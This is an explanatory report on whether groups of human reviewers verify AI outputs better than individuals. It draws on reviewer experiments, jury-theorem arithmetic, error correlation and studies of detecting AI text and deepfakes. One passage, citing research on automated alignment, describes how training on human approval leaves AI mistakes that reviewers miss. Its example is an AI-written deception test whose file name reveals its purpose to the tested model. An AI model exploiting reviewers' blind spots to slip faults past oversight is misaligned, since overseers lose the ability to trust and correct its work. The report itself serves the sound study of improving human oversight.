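# Group verification of AI outputs: whether several people check AI work better than one

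## What checking an AI output involves and where single reviewers fail

Group verification of AI outputs means having several people judge whether an output is correct and combining their judgements into one verdict. The output may be an answer, a proof, a program, a report or an action. Users need the verdict to decide whether to rely on the output, and developers need it for training, since common training methods reward a system for outputs that people rate well. Whether a group checks better than one person depends a good deal on the kinds of mistakes a single reviewer makes.

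*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from evidence law. A freelancer in Britain had to choose between two answers, A and B, to a question about hearsay (roughly, using what someone said outside court as proof that it is true). GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had chosen A and given its reasons. The freelancer had about twenty minutes to search the web, without other AI tools, and found several exceptions to the hearsay rule that seemed to fit. The freelancer found nothing in favour of B, the correct answer, and so became surer of A.

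In this report's terms, GPT-4's answer is the output and the freelancer is the reviewer. The ground truth is the correct verdict, which legal experts had verified and the reviewer could not see. A reviewer's detection rate is the share of real faults the reviewer finds, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs the reviewer wrongly flags. Both rates are necessary because reviewers with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Suppose an AI system answers 48 questions and gets 12 wrong. A reviewer who accepts every answer has a detection rate of zero but an accuracy of 75%. Another reviewer who catches 6 of the 12 wrong answers but rejects 6 of the 36 right ones also has an accuracy of 75%.

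More generally, if a share *w* of outputs is faulty, and a reviewer has detection rate *D* and false alarm rate *F*, then

accuracy = *wD* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *F*).

Accepting everything yields 1 − *w*, so checking improves on blind acceptance only when *D*/*F* is greater than (1 − *w*)/*w*. With a quarter of outputs faulty, the reviewer must be more than three times as likely to flag a bad output as a good one. With one in twenty faulty, the ratio must exceed nineteen. Better AI systems therefore make the reviewer's job harder by this measure, even if their remaining mistakes are no subtler than before. (The formula treats a missed fault and a false alarm as equally costly. Where a missed fault does far more damage, a less discriminating reviewer may still earn his keep.)

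### An experiment with 106 reviewers

The freelancer in the hearsay case was one of 106 whom Recchia and colleagues recruited through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Over several weeks, each judged 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. GPT-4 had answered 36 of the 48 correctly. The researchers told the reviewers only that it was right most, but not all, of the time. For every question, the reviewer set a slider to show how probable each option seemed before seeing the AI's answer, after reading it, and again after the web research. About half of the reviewers, chosen at random, also received six suggestions from GPT-4 for what to look up to test its answer.

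The reviewers with suggestions got 73% right and those without got 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. The suggestions were not very good. For the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a layperson towards the truth.

The change in the reviewers' confidence is more troubling than the accuracy. After the web research, they were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, whether that answer was right or wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but not enough to lower their confidence in the wrong ones. One reviewer who accepted a wrong answer explained that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

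A reviewer who looks for a contradiction and finds none has reason to trust the answer a little more, so even a careful reviewer will sometimes gain confidence in a false answer. Averaged over many wrong answers, however, confidence should fall. Suppose a search turns up an apparent contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and the reviewer knows this. Finding no contradiction then multiplies the odds that the AI is right by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and finding one multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. On wrong answers, the average change in the log odds is 0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.4 × ln 0.25, or about −0.31. Other figures would change the size of this average but could not make it positive, as long as the reviewer correctly judges the strength of the evidence. The freelancers' average change was positive, so they seem to have treated finding no contradiction, or finding support for a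 minor claim in the answer, as stronger evidence than it was.

It is less certain that this should be called "confirmation bias", which means favouring evidence for what one already believes, because no randomly assigned group did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer. Twelve wrong answers is also a small number to generalise from. Recchia and colleagues limit their null result to the simple kinds of help they tried.

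Paying for correct answers did not obviously solve the problem. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same paper, reports that the last 39 freelancers could earn $15 for each correct answer on top of the $17.50 that everyone received per question. They were also explicitly allowed to search for longer than twenty minutes. Few did, and their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

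An earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), had looked more hopeful. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check unaided. Non-experts questioned an AI assistant by chat before answering hard exam questions, or questions about a story too long to read in the time allowed. They beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points. Recchia and colleagues later examined the transcripts and found that, on the exam questions, right answers followed shorter conversations (4.5 human turns on average, against 5.6 for wrong answers), and people did best when they had not consulted the assistant at all. They suspect that people answered the questions they already knew and accepted the assistant's answers for the rest. That strategy can score higher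 than either the person or the assistant alone, even if the person never spots a bad argument, but it loses its advantage once the assistant can correctly answer everything the person can.

The transcripts alone do not prove this, since hard questions would produce long conversations and wrong answers whatever strategy people used. But Recchia and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment with 192 people, on questions that few of them could answer from their own knowledge. People who simply chatted with the model scored 69%, while the model alone scored 75%.

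### Random error and shared error

The 106 freelancers each worked alone. The study does not compare panels (small groups of reviewers who judge the same output), but it is still relevant to what a panel could be expected to do.

If five people check the hearsay answer, one might misread the question and another might give up early. Mistakes like these, which differ from one reviewer to the next, are random error. A majority vote can outweigh them because most of the other reviewers won't have made the same mistake. But all five might also type similar words into the same search engine, read the same page on exceptions to the hearsay rule, and find nothing in favour of B. A mistake that many reviewers make on the same output for the same reason is a shared error, and a majority vote doesn't correct it.

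Using a statistical model of the freelancers' probability ratings, Recchia and colleagues estimated that questions varied more than reviewers did. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between reviewers. Moving from an average reviewer to a fairly good one raised the odds on the correct answer by about a third, while moving from an average question to a fairly easy one more than doubled them. Success therefore depended mostly on the question, which was the same for every reviewer. This is not a direct count of shared errors, because a hard question can leave people uncertain without misleading them, but it suggests that replacing one freelancer with another, or adding a few more, would have mattered less than one might hope.

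Seeing the AI's answer can lead reviewers to make the same errors. Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten freelancers who did the same research without seeing any AI answer. Their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as everyone else's, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points against 4 and 6 in the two main groups. GPT-4's answers may have pulled everybody towards the same verdicts, which helped the weak reviewers and held back the strong ones. The comparison cannot establish this, because it relies on only ten people who were not part of the random assignment. If the explanation is right, a panel loses much of its value when its members see an AI's opinion before they form their own. An independent judgement is a verdict that a reviewer gives before seeing those of other reviewers or an AI helper.

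*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when AI systems carry out safety research, the mistakes left in their work will tend to be ones that reviewers all miss. Training on human approval discourages only the mistakes that human judges notice, so those that remain are mostly the kinds reviewers are worst at catching. AI systems may also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. In the paper's example, a system writes a test for deceptive behaviour in another model and saves it under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. The argument does not rest on measurements of how often reviewers overlook the same mistakes, but the mechanism is plausible wherever human ratings shape an AI system.

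### Faults one can point to and matters of judgement

The file name is hard to think of, but once someone points it out, there is nothing left to discuss. Many faults in AI outputs are similarly hard to spot but easy to confirm, such as a program that crashes on empty input or a proof that divides by zero in its fourth line. In the Lojban part of the freelancers' task, one question turned on whether *klaku* or *krixa* is the better word for crying at a funeral. If a dictionary had contradicted GPT-4's translation of either word, the reviewer who found the entry could have shown it to the others. To catch a fault of this kind, a panel needs only one member who finds it and a way for that member to be heard.

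Other verdicts remain a matter of judgement however long reviewers look. Bowkis and colleagues describe a spectrum from crisp tasks, which have clear criteria and on which experts reliably agree, to fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may differ. Proving a theorem is crisp, and deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy. People can do some fuzzy tasks well, and almost anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define one. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgement on them is systematically flawed. A single reviewer who is right then cannot point to anything that would settle the question, and agreement among the others is poor evidence. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, so polling more of them would not have exposed the mistake.

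Whether checking an output is a matter of judgement depends partly on who checks it. An evidence lawyer could have named the rule that settled the hearsay question. For five laypeople, the same question is a matter of judgement, because none of them can tell whether a supposed exception applies. Even if one of them found the right rule, the others might not recognise it as decisive.

### What a group has to beat

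"Groups check better than individuals" can mean at least three things, depending on which individual one has in mind.

The easiest standard for a group to meet is the accuracy of its average member. Averaging numerical judgements always meets it, because the squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the squared errors. If an output is correct, and one reviewer gives this a probability of 0.9 and another 0.3, their average of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16. Their individual squared errors are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25. The pair would do better than its average member with any two different numbers, and equally well if the reviewers agreed. However, the better reviewer, with an error of 0.01, easily beats the pair. Voting doesn't guarantee that a group will do at least as well as its average member, but it often produces the same pattern.

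A group is much less likely to outperform its best member when its members differ widely in skill. Bowman and colleagues had five people work on each of their two tasks. Without AI help, one person scored 84% on the exam questions against 57% for the other four, and on the timed reading task one scored 89% against 49%. The researchers excluded both high scorers from the results because the experiment required people who could not do the task unaided. The average exam score across all five was about 62%, so a panel of these five that scored 70% would beat its average member but still do worse than its best member working alone.

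Relying on the best reviewer requires knowing who that is. The top scorer in any group is partly lucky, so it is unfair to compare a panel with whichever member turned out to score highest. A fairer test picks the best reviewer on one set of outputs and compares that person with the panel on another. But some reviewers do seem to be better than others. Among the ten freelancers who worked without AI answers, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 in the main study. Recchia and colleagues gave each person 48 questions, enough to make two such scores unlikely by chance alone.

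The third comparison is with one reviewer who has the group's total time. Five people who spend twenty minutes each have spent a hundred minutes, plus any time spent on discussion. If the panel finds more faults than one person does in twenty minutes, the cause may be the extra eighty minutes rather than the extra people. A single reader with a hundred minutes can reach the last page of a long report, while five hurried readers may all find the same faults on the first page. Testing this requires a separate set of reviewers with more time, so the comparison is easy to leave out. Either the group or the single reviewer could do better. More research made the freelancers more confident in wrong answers, and a lone reviewer might likewise use the hundred minutes to become more confident in a mistake.

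How to compare a group with a single reviewer depends on the decision being made. Someone who can't tell good reviewers from bad ones, and would otherwise pick one at random, should compare the group with its average member. Someone with a record of reviewers' past performance should compare it with its best member. Someone with a fixed budget and many outputs to check should compare the group with a single reviewer given the same total reviewing time.

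### The questions now open

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, includes several of these questions in the research agenda of its Alignment Project, which concerns making AI systems behave as people intend. In *Cognitive Science*, AISI considers a model that is more expert at a task than the people rating it, and assumes that each output has a quality that could be known in principle, but not at a glance. It asks whether supervision improves if developers pool several people's ratings, give more weight to confident ratings or to people whose confidence has proved reliable, or let raters talk before they rate. It also asks whether more time to reflect helps or hurts, given that slower raters produce fewer ratings to train on.

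*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, some of them at AISI, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgement that shifts with context, values on which people disagree, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and checking limited by the checker's expertise. A panel is likely to help with some of these more than others. Extra people add attention, but they correct bias only where their biases differ, and they add expertise only if one of them has it and the others can recognise it. Where people disagree about values, there may be no ground truth for a panel to find, and a vote then decides whose preference prevails.

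AISI cites experiments by Bahrami and colleagues (2010) and Navajas and colleagues (2018) as precedents for pooling and for discussion, but the participants judged things other than AI outputs. The institute wants researchers to find out how far those results carry over to reviewers who know less than the system they are checking.

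## Combining independent votes

AISI's first question was whether pooling several people's ratings improves supervision. The simplest way to pool them is a vote without discussion. Each panel member examines the same output alone and answers a yes-or-no question such as "Is this proof correct?" The panel's verdict is the answer given by more than half of its members. A panel with an even number of members also needs a rule for breaking ties, and the choice of rule can matter more than it seems.

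Suppose three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, so one reviewer's mistake doesn't change the chance that the others make one. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.441, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. A majority vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time. Each reviewer makes as many mistakes as before, but the vote is wrong only when at least two reviewers are wrong about the same output.

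### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. His theorem has three conditions. The question must have two possible answers, one of them correct. The voters must err independently of one another. And each voter must be right with a probability *p* greater than one half, which the simplest version takes to be the same for everyone. A larger panel is then more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. For an odd number *n* of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

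*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where *k*, the number of correct votes, runs from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*.

| Each reviewer is right | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

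Adding two reviewers to an odd-sized panel can change the verdict only if the existing votes split by a margin of one and both new reviewers side with the minority. The change can correct a wrong verdict or overturn a right one. If the original panel has 2*m* − 1 members and each reviewer is right with probability *p*, the net gain in the chance of a correct verdict is C(2*m* − 1, *m*) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]ᵐ × (2*p* − 1). The last factor is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below, so adding reviewers who are usually wrong makes the panel worse. The gains also shrink as the panel grows. When *p* is 70%, going from one reviewer to three adds 8.4 percentage points, while going from seven to nine adds 2.7 for the same extra pay.

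The theorem applies to any independent source of yes-or-no verdicts, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites its use for votes among language models. With human reviewers, independence is the condition most often in doubt. A section below covers shared errors.

Assuming equal skill is also a simplification. If one reviewer is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, their average accuracy is 70% and their majority is right 79.2% of the time. The panel is therefore more accurate than its average member but clearly less accurate than its best. For a panel of three to beat a member who is right 90% of the time, two equally skilled colleagues must each be right more than 75% of the time. This is because the panel beats its best member when the square of each colleague's odds of being right exceeds the best member's odds, and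 75% is odds of 3 to 1 while 90% is 9 to 1. An organiser who knows which reviewer is strongest could also give that person more votes.

### Missed faults and false alarms

A reviewer's overall accuracy can be well above one half even if they catch fewer than half of the faulty outputs. By the theorem, adding more such reviewers makes the majority vote more likely to be right about sound outputs but more likely to be wrong about faulty ones.

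Suppose a quarter of outputs are faulty, and each reviewer catches 40% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Each reviewer is then 77.5% accurate. If five such reviewers vote independently, the majority is 82.3% accurate but catches only 32% of the faulty outputs. Accuracy rises because the majority wrongly flags only about 1% of the sound outputs, which more than offsets the additional missed faults.

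The organiser can also reject outputs without a majority. If two flags out of five are enough to reject an output, the same five reviewers catch 66% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flag 8% of the sound ones, which is better than a single reviewer on both counts. If one flag is enough, they catch 92% of the faulty outputs but also reject 41% of the sound ones. The right threshold depends on how harmful a missed fault is compared with a false alarm, and choosing it requires some idea of the reviewers' detection and false alarm rates.

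### Averaging numerical ratings

Reviewers can also give a number, such as a mark out of 100 or a probability that the output is correct, and the organiser can average the numbers. The average's squared error never exceeds its members' average squared error, as noted earlier, and what Scott Page, a social scientist, calls the diversity prediction theorem gives the size of the gap:

(group average − truth)² = average of (member − truth)² − average of (member − group average)².

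The squared error of a group's average rating equals the average squared error of its members minus their diversity, which is the average squared difference between their ratings and the group average. Each member's error is the difference between their rating and the group average plus the difference between the group average and the truth. When these errors are squared and averaged across members, the cross term vanishes because the members' differences from the group average sum to zero.

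Suppose a report deserves 60 out of 100, and three reviewers give it 40, 70 and 85. Their average is 65, so the group's squared error is 25. The reviewers' own squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. Their squared distances from the group's average are 625, 25 and 400, which average 350. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the group's squared error, 375 − 350 = 25. The group is off by 5 and its best member by 10, because the reviewers erred in both directions and much of the error cancelled.

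Unlike Condorcet's theorem, this one is an identity, so it holds for any set of numbers, whether or not the reviewers are independent or accurate. It doesn't show that seeking out disagreement improves the average, though it is easily misread that way. If the reviewer who gave 40 had given 10 instead, diversity would have tripled, from 350 to 1,050, but the average would be 55, exactly as far from the truth as before, because the members' average error would have grown by the same amount as their diversity. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which concerns groups of language models, accordingly defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than spread among the estimates.

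Averaging and voting can give different results. If three reviewers put the probability that a proof is correct at 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45, a majority vote rejects the proof, but averaging accepts it, with a mean of 0.62. Averaging gives a confident reviewer more influence, which helps only if confident reviewers are more likely to be right.

### Recognising what a machine made

Several experiments have pooled people's judgements on AI-made material. In most of them, people judged where the material came from rather than whether it was correct. Whether a person or an AI wrote an article doesn't determine its accuracy, so a panel that is good at identifying AI writing may be poor at finding errors. The experiments still show how well Condorcet's arithmetic predicts the results when real people vote on AI outputs.

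The best result comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer's *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025). Five freelancers who regularly used language models for writing each judged whether 300 English non-fiction articles were written by a human or by AI. Journalists wrote half of the articles, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other half on the same topics. For some articles, the researchers had told the model to paraphrase or to disguise its style. The majority vote was wrong on only one article, an accuracy of 99.7%.

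The readers' individual accuracies, calculated from the published detection and false alarm rates, ranged from 79% to 96% and averaged 91%. The panel therefore beat both its average member and its best one. The result also fits the formula, by which five independent readers who are each right 91% of the time would produce a wrong majority about twice in 300 articles.

In the last batch of 60 articles, individual readers' errors cancelled out. One reader missed all 30 disguised AI articles because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. Another wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles. The majority vote was right on all 60. Russell and colleagues attribute this to the readers looking at different clues, such as stock names for invented people, the flow of an article, or whether quotations sounded natural. On the only article the panel got wrong, in an earlier batch, the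 three readers who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure had all found too little evidence to judge by.

The skill of these five matters a great deal. The researchers found the first by testing a mixed group, then looked for four more with a similar background. Four other freelancers, who seldom or never used language models for writing, caught 57% of the AI articles in the first batch and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, an accuracy of about 52.5%. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports that its participants, who made 2,318 judgements, could not distinguish news written by six families of language models from news written by people. Voting helps very little when individual readers are this close to chance. Nine independent readers with the four freelancers' accuracy would reach only 56% by majority vote.

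Early evidence on whether groups can spot deepfakes, videos in which software has altered a person's face or voice, was encouraging. In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed people ten-second clips of unknown actors from a set of 50, half of them fake. Viewers used a slider to rate how confident they were that a clip was fake. The 304 recruited participants, who each saw about 20 clips, were right 66% of the time. Averaging their answers for each clip gave the right verdict on 76% of clips. People who found the study's website on their own and watched at least ten clips were right 72% of the time, and their averaged answers were right on 86% of clips.

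The recruited group beat its average member but not its best, since 13% of its members scored higher than the leading detection software of the time, which got 80%. The group's 76% is also far below what the jury theorem predicts. Each clip had about a hundred ratings, and a hundred independent voters who are each right 66% of the time would almost never produce a wrong majority. The theorem fails here because some fakes convince most viewers, and collecting more opinions on those clips makes a wrong majority more likely. Averaging helped more with speech deepfakes. In *Warning*, individual listeners rated a random fake clip as more suspicious than a random genuine one 74% of the time. When their ratings were averaged, the fake clip scored as more suspicious 96% of the time.

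The fakes in Groh and colleagues' study came from a detection contest that ran in 2019 and 2020. Newer generators can create a whole scene from a written description, and for some of their clips, viewers are not right more than half the time, as majority voting requires. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, had 87 people judge 36 silent clips. They were right 60% of the time overall, but only 43% of the time on clips that Veo 3, a Google system, made from text alone. At 43%, a majority of nine independent viewers would be right only 33% of the time. This estimate is rough because the 43% comes from six clips, some of which may have fooled nearly everyone and others few people.

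Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, found higher accuracy, 62.5%, among 973 Americans who watched clips of everyday scenes, half of them generated by Veo 3, OpenAI's Sora 2 or Midjourney. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people were right 75% of the time on a mix of genuine and partly faked videos, and clips from Veo 2 were among the harder ones. The researchers in each study chose which clips to show, so the differences between these percentages are weak evidence of any trend. All three studies measured individual accuracy and took no vote. Their participants also knew that some clips might be fake. In *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), where nobody had told the viewers to look out for deepfakes, accuracy was 51%.

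In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) found that a majority vote was less accurate than the average individual at detecting deepfakes. They drew 48 videos, 36 manipulated and 12 authentic, from each of two deepfake collections and had ten online workers judge each video independently. Individual workers were right about 53% of the time on the first collection and 67% on the second, while the majority was right on 44% and 65% of the videos. Each worker judged only four videos, too few to identify the best worker for comparison.

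The breakdown by type of video explains why. Individual workers wrongly flagged 22.5% of authentic videos, and voting cut this to 8%, or one video in twelve. On the manipulated videos in the first collection, individual workers caught 45% and the majority caught 28%. Part of this drop came from ties, because Soprano and colleagues counted a five-five split as "authentic". Ten independent workers with a 45% detection rate would split evenly on nearly a quarter of the fakes. A majority vote among nine such workers, which cannot tie, would catch 39%, still fewer than one worker alone.

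In the second collection, individual workers caught 63% of the manipulated videos, so a vote should have helped. If their votes had been independent, the ten workers would have caught about 71% under the same tie rule, but they caught 56%. Workers missed roughly a quarter of the fakes in which only the sound or only the picture was false, but 58% of those in which both were false, so most were wrong about this group even though they caught more than half of the fakes overall.

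### Judging whether a claim is true

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to the task of checking an AI's answer because its participants judged accuracy, although they judged ordinary news rather than AI output. Facebook supplied the articles, favouring ones that its software had flagged as probably misleading or that people had shared widely. Three professional fact-checkers researched 207 of them. Then 1,128 Americans rated 20 each after reading only the headline and opening lines, spending about 36 seconds on each article. The researchers averaged the ratings in politically balanced groups of different sizes.

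The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the lay raters could see the article's publisher, the average rating from eight of them correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, not significantly lower. With 22 raters, the correlation was significantly higher, at 0.66. Ten raters cost about 90 cents per article.

This comparison makes the lay raters look somewhat better than they were. The average of three fact-checkers' ratings is more stable than any one fact-checker's, so a group that correlates with that average at 0.66 would correlate with a single fact-checker at about 0.57. It is fairer to say that a couple of dozen quick lay readers came close to one careful professional, which is still impressive for the price.

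A group of 26 lay raters who could see the publisher classified articles correctly 83% of the time when the fact-checkers had been unanimous and 74% when they had not. The fact-checkers all gave the same verdict on only half of the articles, so the correct verdict was often in dispute. Allen and colleagues note that individuals often misjudged headlines even where the group did well, which suggests that the group beat its typical member. They compared the group with professional fact-checkers rather than with its best member, so the results don't show whether it beat that member.

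Combining votes may not catch an AI system's wrong answers as easily as it catches false news stories. A false news story may have an implausible headline or a disreputable publisher, and seeing the publisher's name did improve the ratings a little. A chatbot's wrong answers come from the same source as its right ones, often in the same assured tone.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined how individuals judge factual answers from chatbots. When the chatbot was right, people who trusted chatbots or knew the topic were more likely to judge correctly, while those who thought the question was hard for a chatbot tended to reject the right answer. If most members of a panel trust chatbots, their votes will lean the same way, towards acceptance. The panel will then accept more right answers, and presumably more wrong ones too.

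It is unclear how much majority voting would help the freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers, who were right about 73% of the time. If five reviewers had that accuracy on every question and judged independently, their majority vote would be right 87% of the time. But if all five simply accepted every answer, the majority would be right on 75% of the questions, the same as each reviewer alone. Finding out which case a real panel resembles would require counting how many reviewers reject each wrong answer.

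## Errors that reviewers share

The benefit of a majority vote among the freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers would depend on how often they made mistakes on the same answers. Condorcet's theorem assumes that reviewers' mistakes overlap only by chance. When they overlap more often, extra reviewers help less than the theorem predicts, and beyond some point they may not help at all.

### Counting effective votes

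The error correlation, ρ, measures how much two reviewers' mistakes tend to fall on the same outputs. It is 0 when their mistakes are independent and 1 when they always make mistakes on the same outputs. If each reviewer is wrong on 30% of outputs, the share both get wrong is 0.3² + ρ × 0.3 × 0.7, which is 9% when ρ is 0 and about 15% when ρ is 0.3.

Suppose a panel averages the ratings of *n* reviewers whose errors all have variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. With *m* independent reviewers it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent reviewers the panel is worth:

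effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Nine reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.6 independent reviewers (9/3.4). As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at 0.3 a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 3.3 independent reviewers.

| Error correlation | 3 reviewers | 9 reviewers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
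| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula describes how much an average varies, but leaves out any bias that affects every output equally. If all reviewers mark ten points too generously, their average is ten points too high, however low ρ is. The formula is only a rough guide for majority votes, because two panels with the same average correlation can fail in quite different patterns.

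### Outputs that look right and are wrong

Suppose that on 80% of outputs, each reviewer is right 80% of the time. The other 20% look right but are wrong, and each reviewer catches the error only 30% of the time. Within each group of outputs, the reviewers err independently. A single reviewer is then right on 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70% of all outputs.

| Panel size | Ordinary outputs | Misleading outputs | All outputs |
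|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 76.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 9.9% | 80.4% |
| 13 | 99.3% | 6.2% | 80.7% |
| Very large | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

A panel of nine reviewers is right 80% of the time overall, compared with 70% for one reviewer working alone. However, the panel passes 90% of the misleading outputs, up from 70% for the single reviewer. An organiser who tracks only overall accuracy might not notice this increase.

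The error correlation in this example is 0.19, which is the variance across outputs in the reviewers' chance of being right (0.04) divided by the variance of a single verdict (0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21). By the formula, nine reviewers count as 3.6 independent ones, and a very large panel counts as 5.25. But five independent reviewers who were each right 70% of the time would reach 84% by majority, and this panel never exceeds 81%. The number of effective votes also keeps rising as the panel grows, while the panel's accuracy peaks at thirteen members and then falls slightly.

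### Small panels against large ones

Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, used simulations and mathematics to show that a moderate size is often best for a committee that votes on many questions of varying difficulty. This requires that the average member be right more than half the time overall, and that accuracy on easy questions be further above one half than accuracy on hard questions is below it.

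Galesic's lecture slides, *Social learning strategies Collective problem solving* (2017), list estimates from four fields that meet both conditions. In election forecasting, average accuracy was 88% on easy questions and 34% on hard ones. In medicine, it was 81% and 41%. If 80% of elections were easy, a majority vote of five or seven independent forecasters would be right 83% of the time, and a majority vote of a very large group 80%. None of these people were checking AI outputs, and the best group size depends on the share of hard questions, which an organiser seldom knows.

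Biologists have reached a similar result for animals that choose as a group. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014) presents two models. In one, every animal reads the same kind of cue independently, but the cue is sometimes more reliable than usual for all of them and sometimes less. If the cue misleads most of the group at its worst, a very large group is right exactly as often as the cue is good. The 80% in the bottom row of the table arises in the same way.

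Their other model has two cues, one that each animal samples for itself and one that looks the same to all of them. To apply this to reviewers, suppose 70% of a large panel judge an output from their own reading, which is right 65% of the time, and the other 30% rely on the same summary. About 45% of the panel then vote correctly from their own reading. If the summary is right, the other 30% raise the correct vote to about 75%. If it is wrong, the correct vote stays at about 45% and loses. The panel's majority is therefore right exactly when the summary is, although only 30% of the reviewers relied on it. For the majority to be right even when the summary is wrong, more than 77% of a large panel would have to rely on their own reading.

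A smaller panel sometimes avoids the mistake because, by chance, an unusually high share of its members read for themselves and got it right. In the worked example, the benefit of staying small is less than one percentage point. This is a better reason to stop at around nine reviewers than to choose three over nine.

### How far real judges' errors overlap

Most measurements of error correlation come from panels of AI judges, which are language models asked for verdicts. The most extreme panel is one model polled several times. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) polled Qwen3 and MiniMax models this way on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers chosen to be hard to judge. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3% on its own, 47.5% in a jury of three samples and 48.2% in a jury of five.

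A model in which each question has its own chance of a correct verdict, as in the misleading-outputs example, predicted the juries' accuracy well. Its median error on LLMBar was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points for predictions that assumed independent votes. Some of that success is automatic because Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation from the same votes.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 items from each of three collections. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither in the first two collections, and picked the better of two explanations in the third. The majority was right on 72%, 78% and 89% of the items. The best single model scored 72%, 84% and 91%, so the panel never clearly beat it. Independent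 judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% on the first collection.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, reports that a panel of 21 model-and-prompt combinations beat each of its members, though the panel was still worth fewer than three independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compares panels on pairs of answers, one of which is known to be better. The table also includes a figure for people from Kohli, whose three collections have labels from 100 people per item.

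| Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3 model, five samples | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |
| One MiniMax model, five samples | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Nine models from seven developers | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
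| Ten people | 0.08–0.17 | 4.0–5.8 |

The tasks differ, so only the large differences mean much. The human correlations come from Kohli's effective votes, by rearranging the formula. They are probably too low because Kohli took the majority of the 100 labels as the correct answer, so no item in the collections can count as one that misled most people.

Groh and colleagues' deepfake study allows a rough check because the researchers knew which clips were fake. Averaging viewers' ratings raised accuracy only from 66% to 76%. If the ratings behaved like votes, a correlation of about 0.2 between them would explain this, and a crowd of any size would be equivalent to at most five independent viewers. People seem to share fewer errors than AI judges, but two rough figures are weak evidence for this.

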